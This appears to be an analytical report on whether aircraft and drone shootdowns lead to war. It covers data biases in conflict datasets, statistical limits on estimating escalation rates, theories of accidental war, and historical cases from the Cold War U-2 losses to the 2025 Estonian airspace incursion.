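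A change in sources can also distort the recorded rates. For the disputes of 2002 to 2010, the Correlates of War coders relied on news stories about how disputes began and, according to Gibler and Miller, did not try to find out how they ended. Recorded victories became four times less likely than in earlier versions of the data, and cases of one side yielding became ten times less likely. Taken at face value, those figures would wrongly suggest that states had become much less likely to back down.

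Another bias works in the opposite direction, because governments try to avoid actions that might start a war. After the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in 1960, President Eisenhower halted such flights over Soviet territory, so we have very little evidence of what many more shootdowns there would have led to. The incidents we can observe come disproportionately from places and times where someone judged the risk acceptable, so their escalation rate probably understates the risk of escalation in the operations that governments avoided.

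If states send drones to riskier places than crewed aircraft, the recorded rates can mislead. Drone losses can appear more likely to lead to serious fighting even if they are less likely to do so in any given place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing a crewed aircraft leads to serious fighting 2 percent of the time along a quiet border and 8 percent of the time over a rival's air defences, and that losing a drone carries half the risk in each place. If a state sends crewed aircraft only to the quiet border, their recorded rate is 2 percent. If 80 percent of its drone losses happen over the air defences and the rest along the border, the drones' recorded rate is 3.4 percent.

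Political scientists have a partial remedy in the Heckman selection model, which Miller says many adopted from the late 1990s. It jointly estimates what makes a conflict begin between two states and what makes it severe once it has begun, allowing for hidden factors that affect both. To work well, the model needs a factor that affects whether a conflict starts but not how far it goes, and such factors are hard to find. It also needs data on the occasions when nothing happened. Researchers studying pairs of states can easily count every quiet year, but those studying reconnaissance flights would need a list of the missions that governments considered and cancelled.

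### Many incidents, few confrontations

In December 1994 North Korea shot down an American helicopter. West Virginia University's *WVU research reveals patterns behind armed conflicts, bolstering national security* (2024) presents this as one incident in a larger dispute between North Korea, South Korea and the United States that included many other incidents and did not become a war. Counting each incident separately would overstate the evidence that shootings in Korea don't escalate, because they involved the same armies on the same border, and whatever prevented war after one probably helped to prevent it after the next.

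This is also why the rate per event is so much lower than the rate per confrontation. Dividing the 102 wars by 28,011 events instead of 1,881 confrontations lowers the rate from 5.4 to 0.36 percent, even though the amount of violence is the same. A coder who split incidents more finely could lower it further.

The larger number also gives a false sense of precision. Survey statisticians correct for this with a formula for the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry the same information:

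effective number = events ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here m is the average number of events in a confrontation, and r is the correlation between the outcomes of events in the same confrontation. If r were 0, all 28,011 events would count in full. At 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 11,700 independent cases, and at 0.5 to about 3,500. If the outcome is whether the confrontation became a war, every event in it has the same outcome by definition, so r is 1 and the 28,011 events provide no more information than the 1,881 confrontations. For an outcome specific to each incident, such as whether the other side retaliated within a week, r would be lower and the extra events would add information.

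Grouping incidents into disputes reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In January 1973 Iceland's coastguard pursued 16 British fishing vessels, and Gleditsch and Pickering ask whether that should count as 16 disputes or one. The older data contain only one entry for each world war but 12 separate disputes over the Spratly Islands, which have about five square kilometres of land in the South China Sea. One of the 12 consists of the Philippines stepping up patrols after a sighting of Chinese and Vietnamese vessels. Under the six-month rule, a new dispute can begin after every long lull, but the coders stop opening new ones once a war is under way. A long-running quarrel can therefore add many peaceful outcomes to the total, while a world war adds only one violent outcome.

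### What a hundred incidents without a war can show

Suppose a researcher finds 100 drone shootdowns, none of which led to war. How strong is this evidence that drone shootdowns don't cause wars?

If each incident has the same chance p of leading to war, and the incidents are independent, the chance that n of them all pass without a war is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100 incidents, it works out as follows:

| True chance of war per incident | Chance of seeing no war in 100 incidents |
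|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

A clean record would thus be unsurprising if the true rate were 1 percent, and possible if it were 2 percent. By convention, researchers rule out only rates that would have produced the observed record less than 5 percent of the time. For a clean record of n incidents, the highest rate they can't rule out is the p that satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 100 incidents it gives 3 percent, and the exact figure is 2.95 percent.

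A limit of 3 percent is not reassuring, because it is more than half the rate for disputes in general. Lowering it to 1 percent would take about 300 incidents without a war, and 0.1 percent would take about 3,000. If the 100 shootdowns came from only 20 separate confrontations, and the incidents in each confrontation shared one outcome, the effective sample size is 20 and the limit rises to about 14 percent.

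The rule assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones, so it may not hold if the next hundred shootdowns happen over a more dangerous coast, or if software rather than a person chooses some of the targets.

### Telling two rates apart

To find out whether drones change the odds, a researcher has to compare two rates, which takes far more cases than putting a ceiling on one. The required number depends on two choices. The usual significance level is 5 percent in a two-sided test, meaning that if the rates are really the same, the test will wrongly report a difference 5 percent of the time. The usual power is 80 percent, meaning that if the rates really do differ by the stated amount, the test will detect it four times out of five. The number of incidents needed in each group is then approximately

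n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power.

The square of 2.80 is 7.84. For rates of 1 and 2 percent, the terms in the square brackets are 0.0099 and 0.0196, which add up to 0.0295, and the squared difference between the rates is 0.01² = 0.0001. So n is 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 incidents in each group. For rates of 5 and 10 percent, the bracketed terms add up to 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375 and the squared difference is 0.0025, which gives about 430 incidents in each group.

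| Rates to tell apart | Incidents needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 2.5% and 5% | about 900 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 20% and 40% | about 80 |

In every row, one rate is twice the other. A doubling of the risk of war would be a very important finding, but at the lowest rates, detecting it would take more independent cases in each of the two groups than there are confrontations in Gibler and Miller's two centuries of data. At the recent pace of about 23 new confrontations a year, filling one group would take a century. These numbers assume that incidents are independent. If incidents cluster, the researcher has to multiply the required number of cases by the bracketed term in the formula for effective sample size.

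Suppose a study compares 100 drone incidents with 100 crewed ones, and the true rate of escalation to war is 5 percent for one type. The other type's rate would have to be about 17 percent for the study to have an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference. If a study of that size finds no significant difference, drones could still make war half as likely or twice as likely.

The bottom row of the table shows that 80 incidents of each kind may be enough if the outcome is common, such as any armed retaliation. However, researchers may learn little about war from such a result. They can also create the cases themselves, as Lin-Greenberg did with wargames, but they then have to show that the players behave like governments.

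### The record stops before most drone clashes

The dispute data end in 2014 and the International Crisis Behavior data in 2021, so both stop before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, in which the two sides have used drones on an unprecedented scale. The dispute data also end before the shootdowns of the Russian drone over Turkey in 2015 and the Global Hawk in 2019. The crisis data cover those years, but not the American losses near Qeshm Island in 2026. The long-run rates therefore come almost entirely from clashes between people in ships, aircraft and border posts.

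A team led by the political scientist Vito D'Orazio at West Virginia University has a three-year, $555,647 grant from the US National Science Foundation to extend the dispute data from 2014 to 2024. In mid-2026 the Correlates of War Project's list of releases, headed by *(NMC) Data v7 Available, New Data Host*, still had no dispute data newer than version 5.0.

D'Orazio's team is also building MID Live, a service that detects possible disputes in close to real time and posts them online. He argues that early information can improve forecasts even before anyone has fully checked it, and using it that way is sensible for a forecaster. But if the update's new methods catch small incidents that earlier coders would have missed, the share of disputes that become wars will appear to fall after 2014, just as drones become common. To separate the effect of the new methods from any effect of drones,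 someone would have to apply those methods to a few years before 2014 and count the extra incidents.

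## Why do a few clashes grow into wars while most stop?

Researchers can identify pairs of states whose clashes are dangerous, but they can't reliably predict which clash will start a war. This is partly because leaders have often had weeks to decide how to respond to the first incident, and their decisions mattered more than the incident.

### Which disputes reached war

Maoz and colleagues, whose dataset lists each pair of opposed states in a dispute separately, modelled which of 4,548 such pairs went to war. They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature of a pair changes the odds of war when the other features stay the same. The odds are the chance of war divided by the chance of no war. The coefficient for two major powers is 0.647, which makes their odds of war e^0.647, or 1.91, times those for two minor powers. If a dispute between minor powers had a 5 percent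 chance of becoming a war (odds of 1 to 19), a similar dispute between major powers would have a chance of about 9 percent.

Maoz and colleagues ran the same model on two datasets that a computer had generated from lists of dispute participants. This shortcut, which they found in 43 papers published between 2006 and 2017, can pair states on opposite sides of a dispute even if they never confronted each other. The table shows the main coefficients as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. An asterisk marks ratios that are not statistically distinguishable from 1.

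| Feature of the pair | Researched pair by pair | Generated by the EUGene program | Generated from MID version 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two major powers, compared with two minor ones | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| One major and one minor power, compared with two minor ones | 1.3* | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Formal alliance | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Two democracies | 0.08 | 0.95* | 0.98* |
| Each earlier dispute | 1.00* | 0.97 | 0.94 |

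Whether the model supports the "democratic peace", the idea that democracies rarely fight one another, depends largely on a handful of entries among thousands. The researched data contain only one war between democracies, the Spanish-American War of 1898. The generated data contain six, because they pair Finland with the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand in the Second World War. Maoz and colleagues concluded that none of these five pairs had a real dispute, let alone a war. Even in the researched data, the size of the effect is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval for the odds ratio of about 0.01 to 0.6.

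The estimate for major powers is also smaller in the researched data, probably because the generated datasets contain many false pairs from the world wars. Disputes with several states on one side are uncommon but account for nearly half of the pairs, so a few large wars have a large influence in any version of the data.

The result for alliances is more consistent, with about half the odds of escalation in every version. That doesn't prove that treaties restrain allies, since allies may quarrel over smaller things. Iceland and Britain, for instance, were both in NATO when they clashed over fishing.

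As a forecasting tool the model is weak. Its pseudo R² is 0.071. In its usual form, this statistic is

pseudo R² = 1 − ln L(model) ÷ ln L(constant)

where L is the probability that each model gives to the whole set of outcomes that occurred, and the constant model gives every case the same chance of war. A value of 0 means that the extra variables add nothing, and 1 would mean perfect prediction. Suppose that 5.4 percent of cases become wars. A forecaster who knew only this would give what actually happened a probability of 81 percent in a typical case (the geometric mean). A pseudo R² of 0.071 raises that to 82 percent.

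Low values are common in conflict research, and a model like this can still rank disputes usefully. But it includes no information about the clash itself, such as whether anyone died or what either government said afterward.

### Rivals with a history

The bottom row of the table looks odd because earlier disputes don't appear to make war more likely. Counting disputes may be the wrong measure, since some neighbours quarrel for decades over fish or stray livestock. *Strategic Rivalries, Protracted Conflict, and Crisis Escalation* (Colaresi and Thompson, 2002) starts from the idea that conflict between rivals works differently from conflict between other states. It is part of a body of research finding that one confrontation makes another more likely, and that crises within a long-running conflict are more likely to escalate.

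Rivals' behavior between crises also seems to matter. *Precrisis military hostility and escalation in international crises*, a 2020 article in the journal *Conflict Management and Peace Science*, covers 847 cases of two states in crisis between 1918 and 2010. Of these, 54 percent escalated to serious clashes or war. The share was 63 percent when either state had threatened, displayed or used force against the other in the preceding six months, and the article's figures imply roughly 44 percent for the rest. The analysis excludes disputes that began less than two weeks before the crisis, to avoid counting the crisis itself as earlier hostility.

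Each extra day of hostility in those six months was also associated with a 0.7 percent rise in the odds of escalation, which compounds to 23 percent over 30 days. After controls for factors such as a violent trigger, a grave threat and a protracted conflict, earlier hostility still raised the odds by about half, though the yes-or-no measure of earlier hostility was no longer statistically significant in the fullest model. Escalation was also more likely if the previous crisis had been violent, but whether that crisis had ended in an agreement made no difference.

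The article offers two explanations for escalation. Victims of earlier hostility may escalate because their population, after repeated attacks, demands that leaders end the conflict for good. Or a state that has been using force may escalate because it fears that restraint in a crisis will look like weakness. The evidence slightly favours the second explanation, but the odds of escalation rose most, roughly fourfold, for states that had been both victim and perpetrator.

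Israel's air strike near Damascus in October 2003, its first on Syrian territory in three decades, set off a crisis without much prior hostility. Both governments talked of war, but the crisis faded within two months. It is also possible that earlier hostility does not cause escalation and only reflects how serious the underlying quarrel is. A forecaster could use it as a warning sign either way, but a government considering whether to stop its border patrols would need to know, because stopping them might not make war less likely.

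### Why forecasts fail

Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Tipping Points*, tried to predict an earlier step, the start of a crisis. They applied a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, to monthly data on pairs of states from 1995 to 2017. A crisis began in only 42 of about 1.09 million pair-months. The model flagged 87 pair-months, including all 42.

A random pair-month had a 1 in 26,000 chance of a crisis, while one flagged by the model had nearly a 1 in 2 chance. But a government that acted on every flag would have been wrong slightly more often than right. These results also overstate the model's accuracy, because Chen and colleagues tested it on the same data they had used to build it, and it did worse on new data. Two of its three strongest predictors also measure how many crises each state had over the whole period, including crises that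 happened after the forecast.

Chen and colleagues give four reasons why models stall at this point.

Governments try to surprise their opponents and to block moves they can see coming, so the same kind of mobilization can precede an attack in one crisis and a settlement in another. Mediators also tend to step in where the danger looks greatest, which makes the warning signs appear to be weaker predictors of war than they are.

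War harms both sides, so both have a reason to settle on terms that reflect whatever they can observe. If everyone knows that a state is strong and determined, its opponent should offer it more, so the state's strength will change the terms of the deal rather than the chance of war. Fighting then results mostly from things the two sides can't observe and misjudge, which researchers usually can't observe either. Erik Gartzke made this argument in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999); the error term is the part of an outcome that a model's variables leave unexplained. He expected researchers to predict crises fairly well but to do little better than chance at predicting which ones become wars.

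The crisis data also include too few cases. They held 487 crises when Chen and colleagues used them, and the factors that mattered before 1914 differ from those that mattered after 1945. Finally, the most useful facts are secret, because no government publishes how far it is willing to escalate.

Domestic politics is a partial exception. Leaders of less democratic states tend to face harsher punishment for unpopular concessions, so they find it harder to back down. Hostile statements and acts were a much better predictor of a crisis when at least one state in a pair was relatively authoritarian.

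The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 to 1996 is an example. In the crisis data, it starts on 7 June 1995, when Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, travelled to a reunion at Cornell University. But Lee's office had told China's leader, Jiang Zemin, about the trip through a secret channel, and Jiang's representative had not warned of any consequences. Beijing at first only protested. At a contentious meeting in mid-June, the military pressed Jiang to take a harder line, and he needed its support before a party congress in 1997. China announced missile tests in July. Someone who saw only the visit and the missile tests in a dataset would link them directly and miss the June meeting.

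In *What Is Escalation?*, Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) try to capture more of what happens inside a crisis. Human experts and a large language model coded the written histories of 475 crises sentence by sentence, recording who did or said what to whom. For each step, the researchers then estimated how many more remained before the crisis ended. They call an act escalatory if crises tend to continue for more steps after it.

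Douglass and colleagues tested two old theories. In the deterrence model, firm threats stop an opponent, while in the spiral model, threats provoke one. Ultimatums, mobilizations and weapons tests tended to come before longer stretches of crisis, which counts against the deterrence model. Withdrawals, mediation and surrenders tended to come before shorter ones. Battles and attacks did too, to a lesser degree, which doesn't fit the spiral model. The researchers think a bargaining theory fits better. In that theory, heavy fighting shows both sides who is likely to win, while a new alliance or a change of leader creates fresh uncertainty.

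The measure counts a crisis that ends quickly as de-escalation, even when the violence rose because one army crushed the other. This is a serious drawback for anyone worried about war. The measure also counts steps in sentences rather than days. The results are correlations, so a link between mediation and the end of a crisis may arise because mediation comes late, when the parties are already tired of the crisis.

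### Can a war start by accident?

Models explain little of why some clashes grow into wars, so chance may account for the rest. Scholars have debated the role of chance since the early Cold War, mainly in relation to nuclear war.

Schelling built a theory of bargaining on what he called the threat that leaves something to chance. A state can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war over a limited quarrel, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. But it can take a step that might lead to war even if nobody chooses it, such as moving its forces up against the enemy's. Each side must then decide how much risk to bear. If a leader considers war 50 times as bad as backing down, standing firm makes sense only while the chance of war is below 1 in 50, or 2 percent. The argument works only if leaders can lose control of events, which was a widespread fear at the time. The Air & Space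 Forces Association's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) called for strategic forces that would not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first warning.

The political scientist Barry Posen described a different danger, in which nothing malfunctions. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), he warned that a large conventional war could push leaders towards decisions they neither intended nor wanted. *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992) adds that ordinary land, sea and air operations can create pressure to use nuclear weapons, for example by threatening the forces an enemy relies on for retaliation. But Posen was explaining how a war grows after it has started, so his argument lends little support to the claim that a collision or a stray shot can start one.

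Sceptics of accidental war say that wars begin because somebody decides to fight. In *The problem with accidental war*, Quackenbush (2023) objects that theories of deterrence, bargaining and spirals still depend on the idea of accidental war. Its supposed prime example is the First World War, which modern research attributes to deliberate choices. The historian Marc Trachtenberg also doubts that leaders lost control in 1914. According to a review published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for diplomatic historians, he found that German, Russian and French leaders were all thinking in terms of preventive war, which a state fights now because it expects to be worse off later.

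The most obvious way for mutual fear to produce a war that neither side wanted is pre-emption, in which a state attacks because it believes its enemy is about to. According to a Carnegie Council essay, the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three pre-emptive wars in a century: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War. The essay's explanation is that leaders can rarely tell whether an opponent is preparing to attack or to defend itself.

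Reiter's count is good evidence that frightened states seldom strike first. It is weaker evidence that the danger is small, because one of the three wars he counted, World War I, killed about nine million soldiers. None of the three was an accident in the strict sense, because each began with a government's decision to strike.

The disagreement affects current policy. Pottinger and Turpin (2024), writing about the defence of Taiwan, argue that accidents don't cause wars, and that believing otherwise may make Taipei and Washington so timid that they weaken deterrence. The National Interest's *How America and China Could Stumble to War* argues that misperception and other "accelerants" can turn an accidental collision into war.

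### Four beginnings

The dates in four famous cases give the sceptics some support.

| First event | Start of the war or main attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Assassination in Sarajevo, 28 June 1914 | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia, 28 July | 30 days |
| Shots near the Marco Polo Bridge, 7 July 1937 | Japan's general assault around Beijing, 28 July | 21 days |
| False report of Israeli troop movements, 13 May 1967 | Israel attacks Egypt, 5 June | 23 days |
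| Explosion at Mukden, 18 September 1931 | Japanese troops attack Mukden, the same night | Hours |

In July 1914 Austria-Hungary waited almost four weeks after the murder of its heir to the throne, secured a promise of German support, and then sent Serbia an ultimatum. The last days before the war fit the accidental view better, because Germany's war plan required an attack through Belgium almost as soon as mobilization began, which left diplomats very little time. But Tsar Nicholas II of Russia approved general mobilization, cancelled it on 29 July and ordered it again the next day, so he almost certainly knew he was making a choice. The war was largely a case of inadvertent escalation, because Germany's leaders had hoped for a smaller war and some of them expected Britain to stay out.

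The Marco Polo Bridge incident is the best example of a chance clash that grew into a war. Japanese troops were on a night exercise outside Beijing when they heard shots, and a soldier went missing. He soon turned up unharmed, and historians still don't know who fired. Local commanders agreed a truce on 11 July. But on the same day, the cabinet in Tokyo approved reinforcements, and the Chinese leader Chiang Kai-shek decided he could not give up more of the north. Without the shots, there might have been no war that month. Still, both governments could have stopped after the truce but chose not to, and Japan's pressure on northern China made another clash likely.

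The 1967 crisis began when the Soviet Union falsely told Egypt that Israel was massing troops against Syria. Egypt sent its army into Sinai, expelled the United Nations peacekeepers there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, a step that Israel had long said it would treat as an act of war. Maoz and colleagues cite this crisis and July 1914 as typical chains of action and reaction that draw in further states. The states did react to one another in 1967, but Israel's cabinet debated for two weeks before it voted to attack. Some scholars also question whether the war was pre-emptive, because a strict definition requires both sides to have vulnerable offensive weapons and roughly equal offensive strength.

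Officers of Japan's Kwantung Army used the Mukden incident as a pretext to begin a conquest they had already planned. They set off a small explosion beside a Japanese-owned railway in Manchuria and blamed Chinese saboteurs. The damage was so slight that a train passed over the spot soon afterwards. Tokyo had not authorized the plot, and the officers deceived their own government too. Preventing the explosion would not have prevented the war, because the officers could have staged another. This makes Mukden misleading in a dataset, where it can look like a minor explosion that escalated to war within a day.

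A fast response is one clue that an incident is a pretext, because it suggests the attackers had their plans ready. Better evidence comes from who caused the incident and whether the side that went to war ever looked for a way out. The answers are not always clear. Austrian generals had urged war on Serbia before 1914, which makes the assassination in Sarajevo look like a pretext. But the murdered archduke had argued against such a war, so his death also removed an obstacle to it. There is a similar question about whether the reported attack on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964 was a pretext.

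### What this implies for errors by machines

If the sceptics are right, a machine that shoots down the wrong aircraft probably won't start a war. Governments that don't want to fight will investigate, pay compensation or say nothing. A government that does want to fight could use the error as an excuse, but it would probably have found another. Preventing such errors would still save lives, but it would hardly change how often wars begin.

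On Schelling's view, the same error matters more during a crisis. If a leader will accept at most a 2 percent risk of war, an unreliable weapon that adds 1 percentage point uses up half of that, so the leader may back down sooner. A reckless government may instead deploy such weapons on purpose, because its opponent can't be sure that anyone controls them.

Posen's argument applies even to machines that work perfectly. Targeting software could select a radar as a target for sound tactical reasons, without data showing that the enemy also uses it to detect nuclear attack. Testing the software for malfunctions would not reveal this problem.

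The sceptics' case relies heavily on leaders having had weeks to think in 1914, 1937 and 1967. It would be weaker if machines on both sides exchanged fire faster than anyone could intervene. But time to think does not always prevent escalation. In May 1967 Egypt's chief of staff flew to Damascus to check a Soviet warning of an Israeli build-up. He found no sign of one, yet Egypt kept its troops in Sinai.

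## What has followed shootdowns and border crossings by crewed aircraft?

Soviet forces shot down thirteen American reconnaissance aircraft between 1950 and 1964, and the United States did not strike back for any of them. Most of the losses led to a search for survivors and an exchange of angry diplomatic notes. Today crewed military aircraft fly close to rivals' territory thousands of times a year, and almost nobody shoots. But at least twice after a shootdown, an American president seriously considered bombing the side that had fired.

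### Reconnaissance aircraft lost in the Cold War

In *Maybe You Had to Be There*, a declassified article from the in-house journal of the US National Security Agency (NSA), Peterson traced the thirteen losses through intercepted Soviet radio and radar traffic. He left out transports, fighters, and aircraft shot down by Chinese or North Korean forces. According to the NSA's *Dedication and Sacrifice*, Soviet forces made thirty documented attacks on American reconnaissance aircraft, so more than half of the targets got away.

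Twelve of the thirteen losses killed 82 or 83 people, based on crew numbers from Peterson and the Naval History and Heritage Command's *A Brief History of U.S. Navy Cold War Aviation Incidents*. The two sources differ on whether 17 or 18 men were aboard an RB-50 lost near Vladivostok in July 1953. Rescuers saved one of them. Neither source gives a death toll for the remaining aircraft, another RB-50, which disappeared over the Sea of Japan in September 1956. The Air Force listed it as lost in a typhoon, but Peterson considers a Soviet attack probable.

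The thirteen losses can be sorted by the most serious thing that followed:

| What followed | Losses |
|---|---|
| An American strike | 0 |
| The collapse of a summit meeting | 1 (May 1960) |
| At most searches, protests, public accusations or a debate at the United Nations | 10 |
| No public accusation at the time | 2 (April 1955, September 1956) |

The loss of a C-130 in September 1958 led to a dispute that lasted months without any threat of force. The aircraft crossed from Turkey into Soviet Armenia, possibly because the crew had followed a Soviet radio beacon whose frequency was close to that of a Turkish beacon. Soviet fighters shot it down, and all 17 people aboard died. Moscow first claimed to know nothing, then returned six bodies and denied that anyone had attacked the plane. The State Department gave the Soviet ambassador a transcript of the fighter pilots' conversation, but he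 refused to listen to the tape. President Eisenhower made the recording public in February 1959.

Washington reacted to the losses mainly by making further ones less likely. The Air Force grounded its other C-130 reconnaissance flights in Europe for about six weeks and reviewed whether the intelligence was worth the risk. The military then developed a system for warning crews who were straying or in danger, which covered flights around most of the world by mid-1963. Soviet forces shot down one more American reconnaissance aircraft, in March 1964, and its crew survived.

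Secrecy also helped both governments avoid a confrontation, because people who didn't know about an attack couldn't demand revenge for it. The United States waited more than two weeks before announcing the loss of a Navy patrol plane in November 1951, according to ASA Lives' *Cold War Spyplane Incidents*, a list on a veterans' website. A year later, American carrier jets fought Soviet MiG-15s over the sea south of Vladivostok, and at least four Soviet pilots appear to have died. The US government concealed for many years that the opponents were Soviet.

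Peterson mentions a more hopeful theory, that the flights gave the superpowers an outlet for limited violence and the talks after each shootdown calmed tempers. The absence of war is equally consistent with this theory and with the simpler idea that neither government wanted to fight over an aircraft.

Wider tallies count more losses, but none of these losses started a war. The NSA counts more than forty reconnaissance aircraft shot down in Europe and the Pacific between 1945 and 1977. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1992) cites a tally of 38 incidents from 1950 to 1966, in which 108 airmen were killed and 26 aircraft were brought down or forced to land. It also cites a tally of 225 airmen killed or missing.

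### Five incidents

On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a CIA U-2 spy plane near Sverdlovsk, deep inside the Soviet Union. The pilot, Francis Gary Powers, parachuted out and was captured. Another Soviet missile hit a Soviet fighter by mistake and killed its pilot, the only person to die in the incident. The United States falsely claimed to have lost a weather plane until the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, revealed that he had Powers. President Eisenhower then accepted responsibility but would not apologise, and Khrushchev walked out of a four-power summit in Paris. A Soviet court sentenced Powers to ten years, and in February 1962 the Soviet Union exchanged him for a captured Soviet spy.

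Eisenhower's decision to stop flying over Soviet territory removed the immediate cause of the quarrel, but it didn't end the shootdowns. Two months after shooting down the U-2, the Soviet Union attacked an American RB-47 over the Barents Sea with a fighter, and four of the plane's six crew died. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, said that the plane had been over neutral waters and that Khrushchev had congratulated those responsible. The Soviet Union released the two survivors in January 1961, apparently as a gesture to the new president, John F. Kennedy.

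The U-2 lost over Cuba on 27 October 1962 came much closer to causing a strike. Soviet officers fired without permission from Moscow, which makes this a case of accidental escalation. Four days earlier, Kennedy and his advisers had agreed in principle to attack the responsible missile battery if a U-2 was lost. After the pilot, Major Anderson, was killed, Kennedy decided to wait. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that American forces would shoot back if fired on again, and discussed terms for a settlement. Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw his nuclear missiles. The quick settlement probably mattered as much as Kennedy's restraint, because his advisers still expected to attack the batteries if they fired on another flight.

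On 15 April 1969, North Korean fighters shot down a US Navy EC-121 over the Sea of Japan, killing all 31 people aboard. The CIA's *Lessons from Four North* places the worst North Korean attacks between 1966 and 1969, when Kim Il Sung was trying to encourage an uprising. President Nixon considered bombing a North Korean airfield, but his secretaries of state and defence opposed it, the aircraft carriers he wanted nearby needed days to arrive, and the United States already had half a million troops in Vietnam. Instead, he sent the carriers as a show of force and resumed the reconnaissance flights with fighter escorts. North Korea did not attack again in the days that followed, and the carriers left.

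The case counts against any simple rule that enough deaths will force a government to retaliate. Nixon held back because of the burden of fighting a second Asian war, and a president who was not already fighting in Vietnam might have decided differently.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese J-8 fighter and a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot ejected but was never found, and the EP-3 made an emergency landing at a Chinese military airfield. Each government blamed the other's pilot. China held the 24 crew and inspected the aircraft for intelligence. It released the crew on 11 April after the American ambassador wrote that the United States was "very sorry" about the pilot's death and about the landing without permission. This wording allowed Beijing to present the letter as an apology and Washington to deny that it had admitted fault. American surveillance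 flights resumed in May, and the United States got the EP-3 back, disassembled, in July.

Three Russian MiG-31 fighters entered Estonian airspace over the Gulf of Finland on 19 September 2025, and no one was hurt. *Russian fighter jets in Estonian airspace* (2025), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, reports that they stayed for 12 minutes and flew up to 10 kilometres past the border. Finnish fighters met them before they crossed the border, Italian F-35s took over, and Swedish jets followed them towards the Russian region of Kaliningrad. Earlier incursions had usually ended within seconds, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Russian MiG-31 Formation Crosses Into Estonian Airspace* (2025).

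The encounter ended when the MiGs left. Estonia then summoned the Russian chargé d'affaires, requested consultations with its NATO allies and called for a UN Security Council meeting. NATO (2025) condemned the violation as dangerous and noted that the jets were armed. Russia told the Security Council that the violation was imaginary, according to the UN's account of the meeting. The length of a violation is a poor guide to how a defender will respond. In 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian jet after an incursion that, by Turkey's own account, lasted 17 seconds.

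### Airliners shot down by mistake

On 1 September 1983, Korean Air Lines Flight 007, flying from Anchorage to Seoul, strayed hundreds of kilometres off course and crossed Kamchatka and then Sakhalin, both Soviet territory. The International Civil Aviation Organization later concluded that the crew had probably left the autopilot on a fixed compass heading. An American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft had been flying off Kamchatka that night, and Soviet commanders assumed that the intruder was another one. A fighter pilot fired two missiles, and all 269 people aboard the airliner died, including a member of the US Congress. The pilot later said that he had seen the rows of windows and recognised a civilian type, but thought it could have a military use.

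The Soviet Union denied responsibility for several days and then claimed that the airliner had been spying. President Reagan called the attack a crime against humanity, but his sanctions were mild, and American negotiators continued the nuclear arms talks in Geneva. American intelligence analysts soon concluded that Soviet commanders had probably believed they were attacking a spy plane, which weakened any argument for treating the shootdown as the start of a wider conflict.

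On 8 January 2020, Iran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people aboard. Earlier that day, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and its air defences were on alert for an American response. Iranian investigators found that one crew near Tehran had moved its missile launcher and failed to realign it, which put its bearings off by more than 100 degrees. As a result, the operator mistook an airliner climbing away from Tehran for a target approaching the city. He could not reach his commanders and fired without their approval.

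Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting the error. Most of the dead were Iranian citizens or had ties to Canada, and neither Canada nor Ukraine was a party to the confrontation between Iran and the United States. The United States had lost no one in Iran's missile attack on its forces and had already signalled that it would not strike again. The foreign states that had lost citizens pursued Iran through negotiations and later at the International Court of Justice.

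In both cases, tension between two rivals made the mistake more likely, but the mistake gave neither rival a new reason to fight. The victims' governments wanted an explanation, compensation and punishment of those responsible, and a war would have achieved none of these.

A less famous case did lead to further combat. In July 1954 Chinese fighters shot down a Cathay Pacific airliner near Hainan, killing ten of the 18 people aboard. Two Chinese fighters later attacked American carrier aircraft that were searching for survivors, and the Americans shot both down. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, a Chinese gunboat also opened fire but did no damage. Armed aircraft from both sides were in the same area after the first attack, and their pilots could continue the fight without new orders from a capital. In most of the other cases, the forces had separated within minutes, and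 any further violence would have required a new decision.

### What an intercept count measures

Governments that publish figures on foreign military flights often count scrambles, short-notice launches of fighters to identify an aircraft. Taiwan publishes the number of Chinese aircraft instead.

| Defender | Period | Unit | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | April 2025 to March 2026 | Scrambles | 595 |
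| NATO | 2025 | Scrambles | More than 500 |
| Taiwan | 2025 | Chinese flights into its air defence identification zone | 3,764 |
| Taiwan | January to October 2026 | Chinese military flights around the island | 2,264 |

The first figure comes from the *Annual Report on JASDF fighters scramble* (2026) by Japan's Ministry of Defense, and the second comes from NATO's Allied Air Command, as reported by the UK Defence Journal. The Taiwanese figures come from *Tracking China’s Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) and *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026).

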